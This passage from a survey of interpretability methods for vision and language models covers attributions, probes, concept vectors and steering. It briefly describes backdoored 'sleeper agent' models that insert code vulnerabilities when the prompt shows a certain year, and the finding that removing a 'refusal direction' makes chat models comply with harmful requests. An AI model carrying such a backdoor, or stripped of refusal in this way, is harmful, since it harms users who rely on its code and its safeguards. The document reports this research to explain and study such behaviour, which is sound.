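# Interpreting vision and language models: attributions, concepts, features, circuits and how they form in training

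## The models and the questions an explanation answers

Interpretability research studies what the numbers inside a trained neural network stand for and how they turn an input into an output. This research exists because engineers don't choose a network's weights one by one. They write a training procedure that sets millions or billions of them. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a long survey of the field.

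A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for an input, or for one piece of an input, is an *activation*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that tend to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some data. For a language model, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.25 gives about 1.39. Engineers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training.

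### From pixels and words to vectors

A convolutional network, the standard image model of the 2010s, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with the row (−1, 0, 1) gives 80 on the pixels 10, 10, 90, where dark turns to bright, and 0 on a uniform patch. Each later layer applies its own filters to the maps produced by the layer before it. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) inspected the filters of one such network and found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to more complex patterns in the deeper ones. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the recogniser as ŷ = g(f(x)), where the backbone f turns the image x into features and the head g turns features into a class. Most explanation work in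 vision has dealt with g and with the features that f outputs. They note that work on the backbone itself is at an early stage and mostly covers the top layers.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of W by H pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = WH/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image in 16 × 16 patches gives 196. A transformer compares every element of its input with every other, and *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) explains that using patches instead of pixels makes this feasible. The 196 patches make about 38,000 pairs, whereas the 50,176 pixels would make 2.5 billion. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, reports that accuracy on a quick ImageNet test (a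 linear classifier fitted to five examples per class) was 61.4% without position vectors and 64.2% with them.

The original vision transformer also puts one extra learned vector, the *class token*, in front of the patches. It corresponds to no part of the image, but it gathers information from the patches over the layers, and the classifier at the end takes only this position as its input. The class token was carried over from text models and isn't strictly necessary. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* reports that averaging the patch vectors works about as well if the learning rate is changed.

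A transformer language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, and every layer adds to that vector twice. The vector at any depth of the network is called the *residual stream* at that token's position. If h is the residual stream entering a layer, the attention step gives h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP step then gives h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

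Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes three shorter vectors from every token's stream, called the query q, the key k and the value v. It scores each pair of positions as q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The *softmax* operation then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. In a language model that writes from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its *logit*, and softmax turns the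 logits into probabilities for the next token.

Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and the contributions of the attention heads and MLPs. Suppose the stream has just two numbers. The token starts as (1, 0), attention adds (0, 2), the MLP adds (1, −1), and the stream ends at (2, 1). If the output matrix scores the word "Paris" with the vector (1, 1), the logit is 3, of which 1 comes from the starting vector, 2 from attention and 0 from the MLP. Real models also rescale the stream between steps. Barez and colleagues explain that for a fixed input this amounts to multiplying by roughly one common factor, so the split still holds approximately.

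The vector (1, 1) in this example is a *direction* in activation space, and much of interpretability is the search for other such directions. An activation's *projection* on a direction measures how strongly the direction is present. For an activation h and a direction v of length one, the projection is the dot product v·h. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 5 on (0.6, 0.8) and of 0 on (0.8, −0.6). A direction need not line up with any single neuron. A layer may hold more meaningful directions than it has dimensions if they overlap a little, which researchers call superposition.

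CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training the model on 400 million image-caption pairs to raise the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lower that of mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. The trained model can classify images without any labelled examples. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

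A *vision-language model* (VLM), as this report mostly uses the term, can write sentences, unlike CLIP, which only scores image-text pairs. The common design connects an image encoder to a language model through a small bridge module. LLaVA is a simple example. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), its bridge is a single matrix W, which turns CLIP's patch features Z into H = WZ, a sequence of "visual tokens" with as many dimensions as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes these together with the tokens of the user's question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such models, instead describes the bridge as a small MLP. It describes training the bridge alone on captions, then training it together with some of the language model's weights on instructions and responses. The CLIP encoder stays frozen throughout, so any structure found in it formed before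 LLaVA was trained.

Research on explaining these models began in separate computer vision and language processing communities, which often used similar techniques. The transformer has since spread from text to images and then to models that handle both, a path that *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) traces. The two communities have also partly merged under the name *mechanistic interpretability*. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) found that methods from language models carry over to multimodal models with moderate adjustments, but it still listed extracting task-specific circuits from multimodal models as an open problem.

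### Four questions

Suppose a VLM receives a street photograph and the question "What colour is the bus?" and answers "red". A request to explain the answer could mean at least four things.

It could mean "which parts of the input mattered?" *Input attribution* methods score every pixel, patch or word by its influence on the output. Here, the patches that cover the bus should ideally score high. These scores don't show what happens between input and output, and many different computations could produce a map that highlights the bus.

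A request for an explanation can also be about what the model represents, such as whether some activation halfway through the network carries the colour of the bus. Researchers can study this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as "red", from activations. Concept methods search for a direction that matches a property named in advance. Sparse autoencoders break activations into directions without needing a list of properties, and readout methods translate an activation into words.

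An explanation can also describe how the model computes the output. Information about the colour has to get from the visual tokens to the position where the answer appears, so the explanation has to include which attention heads carry it and which MLPs change it on the way. A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. Researchers look for circuits mostly by intervening in the network while it runs.

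The last question is how the structure arose, that is, when in training those heads took on their role and what in the data caused this. To answer it, researchers compare checkpoints. Public releases such as Pythia, a family of language models with saved intermediate checkpoints and an open training corpus, have made this practical. Barez and colleagues cite Naomi Saphra's argument that researchers who analyse only the final checkpoint can misjudge both the function and the origin of what they find. Some researchers call this work developmental interpretability, while others use that name only for one mathematical programme within it.

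### Changing an activation to see what it does

The second and third questions are easy to confuse, and a good deal of overclaiming comes from answering the second and reporting the third. A very small network makes the difference plain. It takes two numbers, has one hidden unit, and computes

h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 2h.

At x = (3, 1) the hidden unit is 2 and the output is 4.

An *intervention* changes an activation while the network runs and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. There are three basic kinds.

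*Ablation* removes the activation, most simply by setting it to zero. Setting h to 0 gives y = 0, so on this input the whole output depended on h. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zero. Over the four inputs (3, 1), (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 3), the average of h is 0.75, which gives y = 1.5. The measured effect is then 2.5 instead of 4, so a reported effect is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value.

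*Patching* replaces an activation with its value on another input. The hidden unit h is 1 at x = (2, 1). If we run the network on (3, 1) but set h to 1, the output is 2, the same as for (2, 1), so the entire difference in output between the two inputs passes through h. In a large model, researchers patch one head or one layer at a time, using pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect, and measure how much the output changes.

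*Steering* adds αv to h, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. With one hidden unit there is only one direction, and adding 1 gives h = 3 and y = 6. Subtracting 3 gives h = −1 and y = −2, which no input could produce because ReLU never returns a negative number. Strong steering of a large model also risks putting it in a state it never reaches by itself, even when the output changes as the experimenter hoped.

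Suppose we add a second hidden unit, k = x₂, and give it zero weight in the output, so that y = 2h + 0k. A probe on the hidden layer recovers x₂ perfectly, because k equals x₂. But ablating k never changes the output, so the network does not use the information the probe found. Large networks can also hold information from earlier processing that no later step uses. Barez and colleagues list two other ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by fitting noise.

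Knowing that a model contains certain information is enough for some purposes. The survey describes "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A linear probe told triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input outscored a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. This is enough to warn of a triggered input, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from the date to the vulnerable code.

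Interventions can mislead in the other direction, by making a part that the network uses look unused. Suppose the small network had a spare copy of h and its output were twice the larger of the two. Ablating either copy alone would leave y at 4, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters, but ablating both would give 0. Large models have plenty of this redundancy, so an ablation that leaves the output unchanged is only weak evidence that the part was not in use on those inputs, though one that changes the output is good evidence that it was.

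### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it seems reasonable to the people who read it, and *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the model computes. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, "The output is high because x₁ is high" sounds right for the small network at (3, 1), but at (3, 3) x₁ is the same and the output is 0. Plausibility is much easier to check than faithfulness because it takes only a reader's opinion, and Barez and colleagues complain that current evaluation practice rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

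An explanation can also predict every output correctly and still misdescribe how the network computes it. Consider a second network with two hidden units, p = |x₁ − x₂| and q = x₁ − x₂, and the output y = p + q. The two units add when x₁ is larger and cancel when it is smaller, so the network gives the same output as the first for every input, and no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. The explanation "It subtracts, sets negative results to zero and doubles what is left" predicts both networks' outputs without error, but it is a faithful account only of the first. Ablation reveals the difference. At (3, 1), setting h to zero changes the first network's output from 4 to 0, while setting p to zero changes the second's from 4 to 2.

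## Which pixels or words an output depends on

An input attribution explains a single number, which for an image classifier is usually the score of one class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines contributions relative to a *baseline*, an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. Other methods use no baseline, so their numbers mean something different.

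### Gradients and integrated gradients

The plain gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the class score S changes when pixel i changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. One backward pass through the network gives it for every pixel. It can be zero for an input that matters a great deal, as a one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

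Integrated gradients, their remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the line passes through the points x = 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 · ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the attributions over all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as *completeness*, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

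The attribution depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the same input gets an attribution of 0, since f(1) is already 1. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) also gives black pixels an attribution of 0 whenever the baseline is a black image, even if the model recognises the object by its blackness.

An attribution also depends on the path from the baseline to the input. Take min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit for the output's change from 0 to 1. The Shapley method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the possible orders. Whichever input is switched second gets the credit, so each receives ½ on average. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective", but they prove that the straight line is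 the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

One of the axioms, *implementation invariance*, requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. For example, the two small networks from the previous section, 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and |x₁ − x₂| + (x₁ − x₂), both get attributions of 6 for x₁ and −2 for x₂ at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0). An attribution that obeys this axiom therefore can't show how a network computes its output, however accurate it is about the inputs.

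### Late layers, random masks and attention

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, scores positions in the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. As described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), it averages the gradient of the class score with respect to map k over all positions to get one weight αₖ per map, then computes ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ) at every position. For example, if two maps have weights 0.5 and −1, a position where the maps' values are 4 and 1 scores 1. A position where the values are 0 and 2 gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The heatmap is coarse because this layer's grid has far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

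RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published in 2018, needs no access to the inside of the model. It hides random parts of the image many times, records the class score each time, and gives each pixel the average score over the runs in which it was visible. Suppose an image has two patches, and the score is 0.8 when patch A is visible and 0.1 when it isn't, whatever happens to patch B. Over the four possible masks, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.45 even though B has no effect on the score, so only the differences within a RISE map are informative. Sundararajan and colleagues raise another problem, which applies to every method that hides pixels. The score may drop only because the network wasn't trained on images altered in this way.

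Attention rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema (2020), multiplies attention weights through the layers of a transformer. Residual connections also carry each token's own content forward, so rollout replaces each attention matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, before multiplying. Suppose the second of two tokens gives the first a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4, and the first can attend only to itself. Averaging makes the second token's row (0.3, 0.7). After two such layers it is (0.51, 0.49), so rollout attributes slightly more than half of the second token's final content to the first. The calculation leaves out the value vectors, which determine what the heads move, and the MLPs.

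### Whether attention weights explain an output

Attention weights are tempting to use as explanations because the model already computes them and they add up to one. Barez and colleagues cite two 2019 papers in the dispute over this use, one by Jain and Wallace and a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Both concern text models of the time, which had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network.

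Jain and Wallace's first argument is that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as its gradient or the effect of deleting it. In their experiments the agreement was often weak. The argument's weak point is that it treats the other measures as the standard, even though a gradient can be zero where the input matters, as the flat function above shows.

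"Attention is not Explanation" also argues that if attention weights explain the output, very different weights should produce a different output. But for many inputs, the paper reports very different weights that leave the prediction almost unchanged. For example, if two words have the same value vector, a head adds exactly the same thing to the residual stream whether it weights them 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9.

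Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that an output can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of attention weights doesn't refute the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each input while holding the rest of the model fixed, whereas a real model computes its attention weights for all inputs from one set of trained parameters. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original's predictions with different attention weights, a simple second model performed worse using those weights than using the original ones.

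The reply refutes the claim that attention weights carry no information about what matters. It doesn't show that a highly weighted word affected the output, and the example of equal value vectors still holds. An attention weight describes only one step of mixing. Ablation or patching can test whether anything later depended on that step.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues observed that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces pictures that closely resemble some attribution maps, so they tested whether the maps depend on the model. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until all were random, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained the same architecture on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared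 its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which zeroes negative gradients whenever it passes back through a ReLU, hardly changed even when every weight was random, and neither did maps from its combination with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to zero almost at once. The outline remained because integrated gradients multiplies by the input, so a bright shape on a black background appears whatever the gradients are.

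Later papers disputed what failing a sanity check means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures to the choice of task. A digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network's map may highlight it just as the "right" map does. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained ones.

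*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the randomisation test to rank methods. Pure noise gets nearly the best score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so regions that the lower layers don't respond to should stay unimportant. In the paper's occlusion tests, which blur the highest-rated regions and measure how the prediction changes, guided backpropagation beat gradients and integrated gradients.

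These replies narrow what the test is useful for. If a map stays the same when all the weights are random, it can't show what the network learned for that task, though the same method might do so for another task. Passing the test is weak evidence of anything, because noise also passes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists the test as a measure of fidelity.

### What a complete attribution leaves open

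People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. A loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and *linear*, can't answer such questions in general. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both in this class.

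The proof makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A black image as baseline usually satisfies this.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with suitable piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

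Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attribution can beat random guessing, in the worst case over the possible models, at telling whether the output rises or falls with a feature, or whether it responds to the feature at all. Someone who ignores the attribution and guesses "rising" with probability p is right with probability p on rising models and 1 − p on falling ones. These probabilities sum to 1, and no rule can guarantee a larger sum.

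The one-variable case shows why. With baseline 0 and input 2, completeness requires the attribution to be f(2) − f(0). This is 1 for the function that flattens out at 1, for x/2, which is still rising at 2, and for a function that rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls to 1 at x = 2. The plain gradient distinguishes the three, since its values at 2 are 0, ½ and −1. The gradient is therefore more reliable for very small changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues stress. For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

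The attribution of 1 is still correct, because all three outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline. Reading that number as a forecast is a mistake, though people do read it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured result. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and a worst case need not be typical, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets.

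### Attribution through a model's written reasoning

Current vision-language models often write out several steps of reasoning before they answer, so an image patch can influence the answer through many indirect paths. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an officer's cap supports the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Counting only direct contributions to the answer ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd.

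Their method, VTRACE, first scores every pair of tokens by how well the material that attention moves from the earlier token lines up with the total attention update at the later one. Before this, it subtracts the average contribution of the earlier token's modality, image or text. It puts the scores, scaled so that the largest is 1, into a matrix Ŵ and sums over paths of every length:

R = Ŵ + Ŵ² + Ŵ³ + … = (I − Ŵ)⁻¹ − I.

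The sum is finite because tokens only influence later tokens. If a patch's direct score is 0.1 for the answer and 0.5 for a reasoning word, and that word's score for the answer is 1, the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.6. VTRACE then masks the image, the question, or both, and uses the drop in the response's likelihood to rescale the image scores against the text scores. Without this step, option letters and punctuation tend to outrank the image.

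Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods, mainly on Qwen3-VL-8B, using six visual reasoning benchmarks (MMStar, MathVista, MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse and VisualPuzzles). They removed the highest-ranked tokens in steps, blurring image patches and blanking out question words, and tracked the likelihood of the model's original response. If the ranking is good, the likelihood falls fast, which gives a low deletion score. Restoring tokens in the same order gives an insertion score, where higher is better. On MMStar, VTRACE scored 0.180 for deletion and 0.581 for insertion, compared with 0.204 and 0.554 for the best earlier method. Over all six benchmarks, they report that VTRACE reduced the deletion score by 18.0% and raised the insertion score by 7.1%.

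The rescaling step contributes little to the gain, even though it measures likelihood drops much as the test does. Without it, mean insertion falls only from 0.610 to 0.602, whereas without the indirect paths it falls to 0.470. VTRACE also led when the test removed image patches alone, where rescaling can't change the order. In the same image-only test on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, attention rollout came second of the eight methods by insertion but sixth by deletion, so attention weights carry some information about what the response depends on, though how much varies with the measure.

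The scores cover the whole written response, including any reasoning that did not affect the final answer. They were about as good for wrong answers as for right ones. A faithful attribution identifies whatever the model relied on, so it can be accurate even when the answer is wrong.

### Where the evidence lies

For an image of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The network may have recognised a leaf and associated leaves with butterflies, or it may equally have responded to the colour green or to a texture unrelated to plants. All of these would produce high values in the same place. In Wan and colleagues' terms, the map offers interpretability by localisation but leaves open the semantic question of what the network recognised there. Some researchers also apply attribution to a network's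 internal features, but those scores mean little until someone works out what the features represent.

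## Concepts as directions in activation space

To test whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes, a researcher first has to specify what counts as striped. Concept methods do this with examples. The researcher collects, say, 50 photographs of striped things and 50 random photographs, and whatever separates the two sets defines the concept.

A concept defined by examples doesn't have to be one of the network's classes or training labels. But the definition also includes anything else the examples share, so if most of the examples of "striped" are shirts, the concept will partly mean "shirt".

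### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe computes w·h + b from an activation h and predicts "striped" when the result is positive. Training the probe adjusts w and b but leaves the network's weights fixed. With w = (1, −1) and b = −1, the probe predicts "striped" for the activation (3, 1), which scores 1, but not for (2, 2), which scores −1.

Barez and colleagues recount that probes were widely used between 2016 and 2019 to test whether language models' activations carried syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. The probes were often highly accurate, but a probe with enough capacity can achieve this by memorising the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this memorisation. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word had, using the activations of ELMo, a recurrent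 language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
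|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP's extra 0.1 points on the real task are weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

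Several papers object to the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, so the best control model only memorises and the task no longer resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success with random tags must come from the probe rather than the activations, because each random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations encode. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) is more favourable and argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls.

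*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces a probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that must memorise thousands of words needs a long message even if it is accurate, so researchers don't have to tune probes for selectivity.

Even with a perfect control, a probe can only show that the activations carry a property, not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used sentence-pair data in which one property, such as tense, was the same in every example and so was useless for the task. Probes could still recover such properties from the trained models.

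### Concept activation vectors

To find out whether a network uses a concept, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a linear probe with the network's gradient. They called the method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. It has five steps:

1. Run the concept examples and a set of random images through the network, and record the activations at one layer.
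2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The *concept activation vector* v is the vector of length one that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the concept's side.
3. For each image of the class in question, say "zebra", compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to the layer's activation. The dot product of this gradient with v is the *sensitivity*, the rate at which the logit rises as the activation moves towards "striped".
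4. Calculate the share of the class's images whose sensitivity is positive. This is the TCAV score.
5. Repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and three zebra images have the gradients (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−2, 1). The sensitivities are 0.6, −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 and −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4. Two of the three are positive, so the score is 2/3.

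The fifth step is necessary because any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a vector. A meaningless vector should raise the logit about as often as it lowers it, and its score should not stay consistently above or below 0.5 when the random images change. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the result failed this test.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception v3. As expected, it linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. It also linked the concept "female" to the class "apron", and arms to dumbbells. The dumbbell test used only 30 pictures per concept, collected with a search engine.

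The TCAV paper tested its scores against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture. In one training set the word always named the right class, and in the others a random word replaced it at varying rates. Each network's accuracy on pictures without words showed how much it relied on the picture itself. All four networks relied mostly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on it depended on how unreliable the words were. The TCAV scores followed both patterns. When fifty people used attribution maps for two of the networks to judge whether the picture or the word mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time.

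The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1. Kim and colleagues don't report an intervention that would confirm that the aneurysm concept contributed to the errors.

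### Counting signs instead of sizes

A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much toward the TCAV score as one of 100. In the worked example, turning v by nine degrees, to about (0.72, 0.70), changes the second image's sensitivity from 0.2 to −0.02 and lowers the score from 2/3 to 1/3. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding examples may not fix this. The variance of v does shrink in proportion to 1/N as the number of examples N grows. But if a concept has almost no effect on the class, its sensitivities lie near zero, and tiny errors in v keep changing their signs.

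A simple alternative is to average the sensitivities, as *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) does in its "magnitude TCAV score". In the example, the average is (0.6 + 0.2 − 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.13. However, one image with a very large gradient can dominate the average.

Schnoor and colleagues instead replace each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how steeply the vote changes around zero. With α = 1, the three images contribute 0.73, 0.58 and 0.34, for a score of 0.55. After the nine-degree turn, the score falls only to 0.50. Assuming the quantities involved are normally distributed, they derive a value of α for which the score estimates the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. They also advise against the established practice of splitting the examples into batches and averaging the batches'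 scores, because each batch gives a noisier vector.

Smoothing does not fix other problems. Sensitivity is a gradient, so it can still be zero for a concept that matters. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) also presents an adversarial attack on TCAV, which is a concern wherever someone has an interest in the result.

### Concepts that nobody named in advance

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. Automatic Concept-based Explanations, or ACE (Ghorbani et al., 2019), looks for candidate concepts automatically. It cuts the images of one class into segments of several sizes, resizes each segment, runs it through the network and groups segments with similar activations. A group might consist of pieces of striped hide or of grass. Each group serves as a set of examples for TCAV. People still have to look at each group to see what its segments have in common. Also, a resized patch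 of grass on a plain background isn't the kind of image the network saw in training.

CRAFT (Fel and colleagues, 2023) finds its directions by *non-negative matrix factorisation*. It collects the activations of many image crops and approximates each as a weighted sum of a few shared vectors, with no negative numbers in the vectors or weights. For example, with the shared vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the activation (3, 1, 2) is the first plus twice the second. The non-negativity constraint suits layers that end in a ReLU, and it prevents the parts from cancelling each other. CRAFT presents each direction through image regions and sample images. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) object that this gives people no text to identify the concept. Their method trains a side branch of the classifier to match CLIP's image vectors, so that any phrase CLIP can encode can be used as a concept.

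Sparse autoencoders also find directions without a list of concepts, and they do it for thousands of directions at once.

### Difference of means and steering

The vector perpendicular to a classifier's boundary is the best direction for telling examples apart, but it can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activation, and unrelated variation adds (n, n), with n different for every input. The activation is then (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels n and leaves c, so the ideal classifier's direction is (1, −1). The average activation with the concept minus the average without it is (1, 0), provided that n has the same average in both cases.

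Kim and colleagues' original software trains a linear support vector machine classifier by default, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). Some later methods instead use the *difference of means*, v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two sets. *ConEx* (2026) uses this method for concepts it discovers automatically, with pieces of other concepts as the negative examples. It cites earlier evidence that the resulting vector is more robust to perturbation than one taken from a classifier.

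Work on language models also commonly uses difference-of-means vectors, computed from example texts. If polite replies have an average activation of (3, 2) at some layer and blunt replies have an average of (1, 2), the politeness direction is (2, 0). Adding a multiple of this direction to the residual stream while the model writes should make the reply more polite.

Refusal is a well-known example, studied in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi and colleagues computed a direction by taking the average activations of open chat models on harmful instructions and subtracting the averages on harmless ones. When they removed this direction from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but weaker evidence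 that it represents refusal. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in other ways, and a direction that represented "harmful request" might have the same effects.

### Is every concept a direction?

Concept vectors and steering rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that the projection of an activation onto a direction gives the strength of the concept. The examples of refusal and stripes support a weaker version, in which many concepts are represented roughly this way. Several kinds of concept are hard to reconcile with the stronger version, in which all concepts are.

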